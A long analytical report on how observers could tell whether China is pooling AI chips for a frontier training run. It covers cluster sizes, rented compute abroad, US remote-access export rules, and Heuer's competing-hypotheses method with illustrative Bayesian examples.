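| All three operating buildings | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Utilisation could be well below 40%, which would make all three runs smaller. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

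The evidence about how Horinger is used is mixed. Huawei's documents indicate that the site has supernodes designed mainly for large-model training and inference, but Cottier and Bye think it probably serves many users with different needs. Its growth also looks like the ordinary expansion of a cloud business. It had about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 that August, and Epoch AI expects a fourth building to bring it to 104,000 by the end of the year.

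An order for enough switches to connect all the buildings would make a single large run more plausible, particularly if Huawei also stopped renting out the site's chips. Satellite images can't show either of these, so an analyst would need procurement records or reports from customers.

### What a missing 80% does to the concentration share

Researchers can also add up reports of individual clusters. Pilz and colleagues did this for the whole world, and compared their total for China with an estimate of all China's AI computing power by IDC, a market-research firm. Their dataset captured between 10% and 20% of IDC's estimate in each year from 2020 to 2024. It probably covers a somewhat higher share of large clusters, because IDC also counts chips in systems too small for the dataset.

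The dataset's largest gaps are for the most important companies. ByteDance reportedly owned about 310,000 Hopper chips at the end of 2024, but the dataset included only about 8,000 of them. It included none of the 230,000 that Tencent reportedly bought that year. Chinese reports often leave out the chip model or give one total for several campuses. The researchers also excluded 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owns because they weren't sure that the chips were all in one place.

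These gaps make it risky to calculate a concentration share from the dataset alone. The Chinese systems in it had about 110,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025. Suppose the largest had 30,000, an invented figure. The measured concentration share would be 27%, but the true one could be far lower:

*minimum concentration share = measured share × coverage*

With coverage of 10% to 20%, China's true total would be between 550,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the cluster would hold only 3% to 5% of it. That is a minimum for the largest cluster's share, because the missing systems could include a larger cluster. If one of them had 200,000 H100-equivalents, the true share would be 18% to 36%. A measured share of 27% could therefore be several times too high or somewhat too low.

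Large clusters may be easier to find than small ones, which would make it less likely that a very large one has been missed. For about two-thirds of the largest known Chinese training runs, the dataset includes a system the developer could have used. But this test covers only models that became public, and a secret programme would avoid announcing its cluster as well as its model.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Coverage of China doubled from 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. If the largest cluster had stayed the same size and the researchers had only recorded more of the existing clusters, its share of the recorded total would have halved without any real change. Discovering one large cluster could just as easily make the share jump. It is safer to divide the largest known cluster by a separate estimate of the national total, as in the calculation for Horinger, and treat the result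 as a minimum.

### Plans to pool scattered capacity

Many of China's data centres are underused, which gives China a reason to connect them other than a secret training run. Four of Reuters' sources put utilisation at around 20% to 30% in July 2025, after local governments built thousands of centres with little regard for demand. The industry ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies on a platform to sell the spare capacity, and an official presentation gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing power nationwide (Malay Mail).

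The ministry's plan of May 2025 called for common standards and for national, regional and industry platforms (Gong, 2025, *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*). China Services Info's *China explores token banks for SMEs* describes proposals made since then, including "computing power banks", where companies deposit idle capacity and withdraw it later, and "computing power supermarkets", where customers buy capacity on demand.

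These are rental markets, where a customer says how much computing power it needs and the platform runs the job at a data centre with free chips. Ten thousand customers can use a thousand data centres without any two of the centres working on the same model.

To train one model across those centres, an operator would have to reserve all the chips at once for months, and many of the centres mix Nvidia chips with Huawei's and other Chinese ones. The links between sites are also slow. In 2022 the government set a target of at most 20 milliseconds for data to travel across the network, which is fast enough for websites, but many western centres had not met it by July 2025. Chips in one building can exchange messages in microseconds, more than a thousand times faster than the target.

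A national platform can monitor computing facilities without controlling them. According to official figures, China's platform monitored 1,129 facilities at the end of 2025 but could schedule work on only 110,000 of the country's 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power, or about 7% (Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026)). A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. By July 2026 the platform had connected to around 70% of the country's AI computing resources, according to Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026). Most of that connected capacity was probably still outside the platform's control, since the schedulable part would have had to grow tenfold in a few months to cover all of it.

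Some Chinese experts want to combine the country's computing resources as well as trade them. Liu Yunjie, a prominent network scientist, proposed in a Communist Party journal in October 2026 that better networks could integrate these resources into "one immense supercomputer". He cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training at a single site, according to Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. If that result holds for large models, it weakens the assumption that a large training run needs a single large site. But a test between a few well-matched sites would not show that hundreds of different data centres could do the same.

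Liu's article appeared a week after the Party and the government issued guidelines for an integrated national computing network. The industry ministry's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for inference capacity to follow demand (City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*). This approach fits a public utility better than a single training programme.

A rental platform could still make it easier for the state to gather chips later. It gives officials a list of which chips are where and how busy they are, and it may let them move customers off the best ones. The first outward sign would probably be customers losing access to several large sites at about the same time, without a matching fall in the sites' electricity use.

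### A fictional centralised site and the public record

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes what full concentration might look like. In the scenario, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and creates a guarded development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station. One group of developers uses nearly half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. According to a commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, the forecast behind the scenario included domestic, smuggled and legally imported chips, and still had China significantly behind in 2027.

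The scenario is hypothetical, but it implies several signs that an analyst could look for:

- *Construction and power.* If China added about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 80% of them would be 880,000. At Horinger's ratio, they would need about 1.8 gigawatts, more than ten times what Horinger uses. Satellites would probably reveal cooling equipment on that scale months before the site was full.
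- *Deliveries.* Huawei and importers of foreign chips would send most of their accelerators to one place. Cloud companies that had expected them would report delays or cut their spending forecasts.
- *Shortages elsewhere.* All other Chinese users would share a fifth of the new supply. Rental prices would rise, and companies would ration access to their models.
- *Networking.* The site would need tens of thousands of switches. A few manufacturers would have to fill the orders, so their other customers might notice longer waits.

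A chip shortage could cause the delays, high prices and rationing even if there were no central site. The site itself and the orders for network equipment would be harder to explain without a single cluster.

According to the public record for 2026, the largest known Chinese sites each have at most a few per cent of China's AI accelerators, and Beijing appears to have divided its small quota of H200s roughly equally among competing companies. No public case described here shows a state taking accelerators from several owners and joining them to train one model.

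The closest example of chips being gathered into one cluster is probably Sugon 8000, which opened in Zhengzhou in July. It holds 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards in a single machine room, connected by more than 1,600 kilometres of cable, and is officially backed as a core part of a national computing network. But Global Times describes a new machine with new hardware, not chips collected from other owners. The Zhengzhou node also offers more than 100,000 cards to outside users, according to Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026). Its chief designer suggested that it could ease the shortage of inference capacity, and estimated that it could meet 5% to 10% of China's inference demand if used for nothing else. The machine could be reassigned to one large training run without any new purchase or delivery, so its users would be better placed than customs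 analysts to notice the change.

A state could redirect chips from one developer to another, as companies have done. In 2024 Elon Musk had Nvidia send thousands of accelerators meant for his car company, Tesla, to Twitter and xAI, according to the headline of a news report by Kolodny listed in *‘AI hardware’ directory*. This need not have changed Nvidia's total sales, so only someone who could see the delivery addresses or the instruction itself would have known that the chips were going to a different developer.

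## Training across several sites or in other countries

A developer could do a very large training run without a large cluster at home by training one model across several sites or using a cluster in another country. Each method weakens the evidence in a different way.

### Why distance slows training

Large clusters divide each training step at two levels. Each group of chips holds one copy of the model, and the chips within a group exchange intermediate results many times per step. The groups process different data, and at the end of the step they combine the changes they have computed for the model's parameters.

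Exchanges within a group must take microseconds, but a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so developers keep each group at one site. Groups exchange data with each other only once per step, so those exchanges can cross long distances if the link carries enough data.

Suppose a developer splits the earlier example run equally between two sites with 50,000 H100s each, and the model has a trillion parameters.

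1. At two bytes per parameter, one update is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.
2. A step on 60 million tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 chips finish it in about 9 seconds.
3. A link of 400 gigabits per second needs 40 seconds to carry one update each way.

If the chips waited for the transfer after every step, they would compute for only 9 of every 49 seconds. The next table shows how that share would change with other links and less frequent exchanges.

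| Link speed | Time to send one update | Exchange every step | Every 100 steps | Every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 0.1% | 5% | 22% |
| 400 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | 19% | 96% | 99% |
| 16 terabits per second | 1 second | 90% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

Developers can also send data while the chips compute. A link of about 1.8 terabits per second could then keep up with an exchange at every step. A single pair of long-distance fibres can carry several times that, so a large cloud company can afford the bandwidth between two campuses. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need more bandwidth. If a model used a tenth of them, each step would take about a tenth of the time, but the update would be just as large.

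### Exchanging updates less often

Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method for reducing these exchanges, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then average their changes and continue training from the result.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. In DeepMind's first experiments, on models of up to 400 million parameters, eight groups of chips exchanged updates 500 times less often than in conventional training, and the models performed about as well. In Google's later tests, on models of up to 10 billion parameters, quality fell as the number of groups rose, but it fell less for larger models. These results are encouraging for developers, but a trillion-parameter model is a hundred times larger than the largest of these, so they don't establish how much quality a frontier model would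 lose.

Efficiency figures for training across several sites can leave out any extra data needed to produce an equally good model. For example, the 98% that Liu Yunjie cites for training across 2,000 kilometres presumably compares only speed with that of a single site.

### The largest multi-site runs

The biggest companies already train frontier models across several sites. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre, with the groups exchanging updates at every step. Each group's rated 16-bit speed equals that of about 4,200 H100s, but Google did not say how many groups it used. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated fibre network between its new AI campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,000 kilometres apart,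 so that they could work on the same training job.

These are linked campuses, each a large cluster in its own right. One company controls the chips, the software and the network.

Runs on loosely connected machines are much smaller. In late 2024, Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using machines in several countries. That implies about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of this kind, had 72 billion parameters and used about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only a thousandth of the estimate for xAI's Grok-3.

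In 2025 Prime Intellect also spread reinforcement learning across separate machines, with a 32-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-2.

An analyst looking for a frontier run can therefore ignore scattered machines for now, but should treat a company's linked campuses as one possible cluster. Huawei's data centre at Wuhu probably has at least as much computing power as its site at Horinger. If Huawei linked the two sites, they would have about 160,000 H100-equivalents and could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, slightly more than the estimate for Grok-3. Neither site could do that alone. There is no public evidence that Huawei has linked them for training.

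### Chinese engineers in Malaysia

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives that March, and that their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. If each server had eight accelerators as fast as an H100, the 2,400 chips could have performed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is about a third of the estimate for GPT-4, so the case shows that Chinese companies trained abroad but not that they attempted a frontier run there.

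Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken local rules, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Malaysian law did not treat servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods at the time, and the ministry said data centres could make their own commercial decisions. The US position also appeared permissive. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

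When a Chinese customer rents servers in Malaysia, the servers appear only in Malaysia's import figures, because customs offices do not record services such as server rental. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Rented capacity helps explain those rankings, although some of the chips may have gone on to China.

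### How much computing power Chinese companies use abroad

IFP estimated that Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100-equivalents of computing power abroad in late 2026, and ChinaTalk estimated about 1.2 million. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites IFP's forecast that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. A third of the 8.8 million H100-equivalents IFP expected for 2027 would be about 2.9 million, nearly three times its estimate for late 2026. New American restrictions have since made that growth less likely.

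An eighth of ChinaTalk's figure for capacity abroad would be enough to match Grok-3's training compute in 90 days, but that capacity is divided among many landlords and tenants. The known leases are too small for such a run. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan would support a 90-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter of the estimate for Grok-3.

In Southeast Asia, the Singapore-based cloud company Aolani planned to lease advanced computing capacity to ByteDance. The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia* reports that banks stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project in November 2026, and that ByteDance might abandon it. At $35,000 to $51,000 per accelerator, $500 million would pay for about 10,000 to 14,000 chips. The project could be larger, since the loans may have covered only part of its cost.

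Chinese companies have also owned chips abroad through subsidiaries. According to Asia Times, Reuters reported industry estimates that hundreds of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips may have reached such subsidiaries. The purchases supposedly came after Washington announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That announcement left some companies unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

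The size of those purchases is in doubt. An Nvidia official told reporters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already required it by letter to obtain licences (The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026)). Nvidia could still have sold chips to server makers that then sold them to Chinese subsidiaries. Company registers and Nvidia's sales records could together show whether this happened on a large scale.

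Even good evidence about a model's hardware may not show where the training took place. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group used Nvidia's Blackwell chips to develop their latest models. If he is right, the chips could have been smuggled into China or rented legally in Malaysia.

### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls to rented computing power. The legal text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), has two main requirements that affect data centres abroad.

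The first applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Owners and operators also need a licence if they begin to supply such companies after the chips arrive. Data centres that already did so must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. The requirement excludes systems that only recommend products or content to users.

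The second requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenant is. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Earlier press accounts also named Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), but the rule does not list them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

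A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For an H100, this is its 8-bit speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by eight, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a ninth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. A licence application alone therefore doesn't suggest a frontier run.

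The threshold also covers "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A rental service that moves customers' jobs between two sites could meet this definition even if the link between them were far too slow to train one model across both.

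The Bureau also claims that its 2023 rule already covered chips abroad when a Chinese company was the only remote user or used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight report that the Bureau advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose their violations voluntarily. Data centres and suppliers may contest the claim, given the Bureau's earlier advice on rented capacity, but any disclosures would give American officials a record of past leases.

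### Nvidia's halt and later trade data

The Financial Times reported a week after the rule took effect that Nvidia had paused server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro passed the instruction on to buyers, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries*. Neither they nor Nvidia immediately responded to questions. One source called the halt a stopgap until Washington explained how to obtain licences, and American-owned operators seemed to be exempt (Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026)).

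The rule will make trade figures from before and after 19 November hard to compare. The Tech Portal relays a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad before the rule arrived. If landlords ordered chips for them, Southeast Asian imports may have peaked that autumn because buyers were ordering ahead of the rule, as happened with memory shipments in December 2024. Shipments already on their way could still arrive within 30 days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), so January 2027 will be the first full month without them.

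A fall in imports would be weak evidence of how much computing power Chinese companies were using. Suppose Malaysia imported $2 billion of AI servers a month, of which $1.2 billion went to American operators. If all other deliveries stopped, imports would fall by 40%, but Chinese tenants could continue to use chips that landlords had already installed. If those tenants later lost access, the loss would not show up in import figures. Chip rental prices falling in Johor and rising in China would be better evidence of it.

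National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a licence exception for manufacturing remains available in some cases. If server factories in Johor use it while cloud companies wait for licences, a larger share of the chips Malaysia imports will leave the country again inside finished servers.

Imports may also rise in countries outside the five. That could reflect Chinese demand moving there, but American cloud companies and local developers are building data centres in many of them. Washington can add countries to the list, which would cause further breaks in the data.

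### What each route leaves for observers

Splitting a training run across linked campuses only moderately weakens the evidence that a single large site would provide. Each campus still needs thousands of chips, dense cooling and a large power supply, and satellites can see the cooling and power equipment. It is harder to establish that the campuses work together, because the long-distance link is a much smaller purchase than the network inside each campus, and cloud companies buy such links for many reasons. Knowing that one operator had reserved both campuses for the same months would help more than knowing about the link.

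Computing capacity abroad weakens the evidence from chip purchases and cluster building much more if analysts look only inside China. Satellite images can show a cluster in Johor as easily as one in Inner Mongolia, but they don't show who rents it. Chinese companies have an ordinary commercial reason to rent abroad, since they can't legally buy the best chips at home.

In the earlier illustration, an analyst had a 50% chance of seeing one large site if there was a concentrated effort and a 5% chance if there was none. Suppose the possibility of linked or foreign sites lowers the first figure to 30% for sites in China. Finding a site would still be useful evidence, raising a 10% belief in a concentrated effort to 40% instead of 53%. Failing to find one would be even less reassuring than before, reducing that belief to about 8% instead of 6%.

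The new rules create records that could partly make up for this. Exporters that use the exemption for American companies must file monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parents, and the destination, product, quantity and date, according to National Law Review. Malaysia has told operators with advanced chips to follow the American rules, The Rakyat Post reports, and its trade minister has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that Malaysian data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required permits to move advanced American chips out of or through the country (The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*).

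| Record | Who holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports on exempt exports | US government | Which American companies received how many chips |
| Licence applications for data centres | US government | Planned Chinese use above the threshold |
| Customer checks | Data centres and their suppliers | Who owns the companies renting chips |
| GPU and power disclosures | Malaysian government | Whether imported chips are installed and running |
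| Leases and loans | Landlords, tenants and banks | The tenant, site and length of a contract |

Most of these records are confidential, so they will help governments more than independent researchers. A lease for 100,000 chips at one site, with one Chinese tenant for several months, would be much stronger evidence of a training run than Malaysia's import total, though the tenant could still be using the chips for inference. Power data could help distinguish training from inference, because a long training run keeps nearly all its chips busy day and night, while demand from users usually rises and falls. But an operator that fills quiet hours with other work could produce the same steady load.

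## Other explanations for a surge and how to weigh them

A surge in chip purchases has at least four ordinary explanations. Buyers may be stocking up before a restriction or may need the chips to serve their users. Dealers may be buying to resell at a profit, or many separate companies may be building data centres because of government subsidies. An analyst who asks only whether a surge fits a concentrated training effort will nearly always find that it does, even when the cause is one of these others.

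### Heuer's method

Richards Heuer, who wrote for the CIA's analysts, described a method for such problems in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He asks analysts to list every reasonable explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They first work across each row, judging how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation. They then work down the columns and try to disprove each explanation, because it is easy to compile a long list of supporting evidence for almost anything.

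Heuer compares evidence that fits many explanations to a high temperature, which is a sign that a patient is ill but is little help in working out which illness it is. Similarly, a surge in chip purchases shows strong demand but not the reason for it.

Intelligence agencies adopted Heuer's method and others like it to reduce bias and avoid failures such as the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, according to Dhami et al. (2019). The next table applies Heuer's method to chips. The last column rates how well each observation distinguishes a concentrated effort from the other four explanations.

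| Observation | Concentrated effort | Front-loading | Inference demand | Resale or speculation | Subsidised building by many firms | Separates a concentrated effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | One fast model with fast links | Whatever the rule will ban | Chips with ample memory; mixtures are fine | Whatever has the highest markup | Often Chinese chips, in mixtures | Somewhat |
| Number of buyers | One, or several acting for one user | Many | A few big service companies and many small ones | Many dealers | Many, including local governments | Somewhat |
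| Timing | Follows work on one site | Peaks before a rule, then drops | Follows growth in users | Follows prices | Follows subsidy programmes | Hardly |
| Network purchases | Enough to join most of the new chips | Few until installation | Mostly within servers and supernodes | None | Many separate small networks | Strongly |
| Resale | Almost none | Some, if the rule is milder than expected | Little | Most of the chips | Some, when projects fail | Somewhat |
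| Operating rates | Low during testing, then high day and night | Low while chips are in storage | High, with daily peaks | Close to zero | Often low | Somewhat |
| Final location | One site, or a few linked ones | Warehouses and existing sites | Many sites | Scattered | Many provinces | Strongly |

The two strong rows concern what happens after the purchase. The other rows are more useful for ruling out particular explanations. For example, if most of the chips were on sale again within six months, a concentrated effort would become very unlikely. If none were, front-loading and inference demand would both remain plausible.

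Speculation is a more plausible explanation when prices are rising. Asking prices for servers with eight H200s roughly tripled in mainland China in the year to October 2026, so a dealer could have made a large profit on servers that nobody switched on.

Subsidised building can also produce a large surge without any large cluster. The intelligence company Strider counted more than 250 AI data centres in China's national network in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* reports that some projects funded by the industry ministry were to have just 1,024 GPUs each by 2025. If all 250 centres were that size, they would need 256,000 chips in total, more than the 200,000 in xAI's Colossus in March 2025. But no single centre could train a model anywhere near the size of Grok-3.

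Several explanations can be true at once. The Chinese companies that ordered H20s in early 2025 probably wanted them for inference and feared a ban. A state preparing a very large training run would also have reason to buy before a ban took effect. The table is therefore most useful for asking what caused most of a surge.

### A worked example

Heuer suggests that analysts can replace the words in such a table with numbers by estimating how probable each observation would be if each explanation were true. These probabilities give the likelihood ratios. All numbers in the following example are illustrative.

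1. The analyst starts with a 5% belief that a rival has begun a concentrated effort. The odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053.
2. Purchases surge by an unusual amount. The analyst thinks there was an 80% chance of this with a concentrated effort and a 50% chance without one, a ratio of 1.6. The odds rise to 0.084, which is a probability of about 8%.
3. The analyst then learns of an aggregation sign, an order for enough switches to join most of the new chips at one site. The chance of seeing this is 40% with an effort and 5% without one, a ratio of 8. The odds rise to 0.67, or about 40%.

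The analyst can multiply the two ratios only if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether there is an effort, the surge does not change the probability of the switch order. In practice, a company that buys more chips also buys more switches, so the analyst should choose the probabilities in the third step assuming the surge has happened.

The 5% chance of a large switch order without an effort is an average over the ordinary explanations for the surge. Suppose the analyst thinks that, without an effort, the surge has a 40% chance of being due to inference demand, 30% to front-loading, 20% to subsidised building and 10% to resale. If the chances of a large switch order under these explanations are 6%, 3%, 8% and 1%, the weighted average is 5%. If the analyst then found that subsidised building was the only ordinary explanation left, that chance would rise to 8%, the ratio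 would fall from 8 to 5, and the final belief would fall from 40% to about 30%.

The starting belief matters even more. With the same two signs, an analyst who started at 1% would finish at about 11%, while one who started at 20% would finish at 76%. Analysts who agree about all the evidence can therefore still disagree about whether to raise an alarm.

### Several reports from one source

Suppose three newspapers report the switch order, all relying on the same official. The second and third reports would have appeared whether or not the official was right, so they add almost nothing, and the probability is still 40% at most. An analyst who multiplied the odds by 8 for each report would wrongly arrive at 98%.

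The analyst's belief should be lower if the official might be wrong. Suppose a real order would always lead to a report, but there is a 4% chance of a false report when there is no order. The chance of a report is then 42.4% with an effort and 8.8% without one. The ratio is 4.8 instead of 8, and the analyst's belief rises from 8% to only 29%. A second report from an independent source would raise it to almost 40%. Further confirmation could raise it little further, because the analyst could be certain of the order and still not know its purpose.

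News reports about chips often share a source. Reuters and MT Newswires, for example, both took their reports of H20 orders from The Information. Estimates such as ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's can also share a source. An analyst should trace each claim to the person, document or measurement behind it before counting it as separate evidence.

### A test on the United States

American companies disclose much more than Chinese ones, so the United States is a useful case for checking how chip purchases could cause a false alarm. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five companies were competing with one another, and all except Meta rent out computing power to other companies. A foreign analyst who watched only purchases might have wrongly inferred that the United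 States was gathering chips for one enormous project.

A rule that flagged fast growth would have done no better. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so flagging every owner whose stock doubled in a year would have flagged the average owner. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI split the 2025 total about equally between inference and research and development, which includes training. It also rents nearly all of its chips, so a list of chip buyers would have shown the companies it rents from instead.

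Purchases would also have ranked the companies badly. At the end of 2025 Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times the 615,000 that Epoch AI estimates xAI was using, but xAI did the larger known run. Meta used 32,000 H100s for its largest disclosed run of 2025. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have taken about 14 months to match the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok-3.

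False alarms also outnumber correct ones when concentrated efforts are rare. Suppose the world has 20 large buyers and one is making such an effort. A purchase rule that flags 90% of real efforts and 75% of ordinary buyers would produce about 16 false alarms for each correct one. An analyst could reduce the false alarms by requiring a much bigger surge, but would then miss a developer that built a single cluster without buying an exceptional number of chips.

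These alarms would not really be false, since a commercial build-up can still produce a strategically important model. xAI trained Grok-3 to compete with other companies, and a government could later take over or borrow a company's cluster. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses a possible national project, argues that the security problems of advanced AI need solving whether or not the government starts one. A foreign government worried about American AI would be wrong to ignore a cluster just because its owner built it to make money.

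But the objection only concerns how large a run a rival could carry out. Used together for 90 days at 40% utilisation, all 1.74 million H100-equivalents available to OpenAI at the end of 2025 could have performed about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 12 times the estimate for Grok-3. That capacity is worth monitoring, but it is very little evidence that such a run was under way.

A developer can also shorten the warning time by reassigning chips it already has. If OpenAI had moved the half of its computing power that served users to research and training, it would have roughly doubled its capacity for that work without buying any chips. Customers would have noticed slower or missing services long before Nvidia's accounts showed any change.

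### Missed warnings

A rival could also prepare a very large run without causing a noticeable surge. It might hide the site, use chips it bought years earlier, buy from domestic suppliers or draw attention elsewhere.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders fail to find it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. The cooling at a site with 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. An automated satellite search cited in the paper found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but none of the four below that size.

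Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if its owner actively conceals it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A site with 100,000 could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, two-thirds of the estimate for Grok-3. Hidden sites therefore matter for runs close to the frontier of early 2025, but much less for runs several times larger.

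By one estimate, about a million of the roughly 20 million chips made so far have no known owner, which suggests a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is weaker than it appears, because a company known to own a million chips could still put some of them in a secret building.

Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suspects that a large military complex near Beijing may hide a data centre for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but says the Communist Party would conceal it if the programme existed. Heuer would keep the idea on the list, since he warns against rejecting deception merely because no evidence of it has appeared. But the lack of evidence can't count in the idea's favour.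 If a well-hidden programme had a 90% chance of leaving no public trace, and an ordinary complex would certainly leave none, the ratio of these probabilities is 0.9, and a 5% belief in the programme would fall to about 4.5%.

Old stockpiles have already surprised analysts once. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, is an investment firm that used AI to study financial markets. It had 1,000 GPUs by 2019 and then spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only four other Chinese companies had as many chips at the time, all of them large technology companies. An analyst looking for AI developers would have had little reason to watch an investment firm, and one who started looking when DeepSeek became famous would have missed the purchases by years.

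Customs records and Nvidia's accounts cover less of China's new AI computing capacity than they did in 2024, because more of it now comes from domestic chips. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia during the previous year as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

Deliberate misdirection is harder to assess, because the best-known argument for it is mostly speculation. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas imagines how a Chinese planner would respond to export controls. He expects China to pool its chips and perhaps to disguise large clusters as aluminium smelters or other heavy users of electricity. He also suggests that an official target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025 may have been a feint, meant to look ambitious without alarming Washington. Official figures put China's AI computing power at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of that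 year. The two numbers may count different kinds of computing, but a government trying to appear weak would have had little reason to publish the larger one.

Heuer recommends noting how easily a rival could fake or hide each piece of evidence. A company can mislead cheaply by placing a huge chip order and canceling it a month later. Faking 150 megawatts of working cooling equipment at a site with no chips would cost far more. A smelter could explain a site's electricity use, but not rows of chillers. Physical evidence is therefore more reliable than orders against a rival that wants to look stronger than it is, though a rival that hides well can still go undetected.

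### Is Beijing centralising its AI effort?

Analysts disagree about whether China is pursuing AGI as a national project. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that it is. He traces the goal through official documents from a 2017 national plan to the "AI+" plan of August 2025. In his view, Beijing pursues both advanced research and wide use of AI across the economy, and treats the two as supporting each other.

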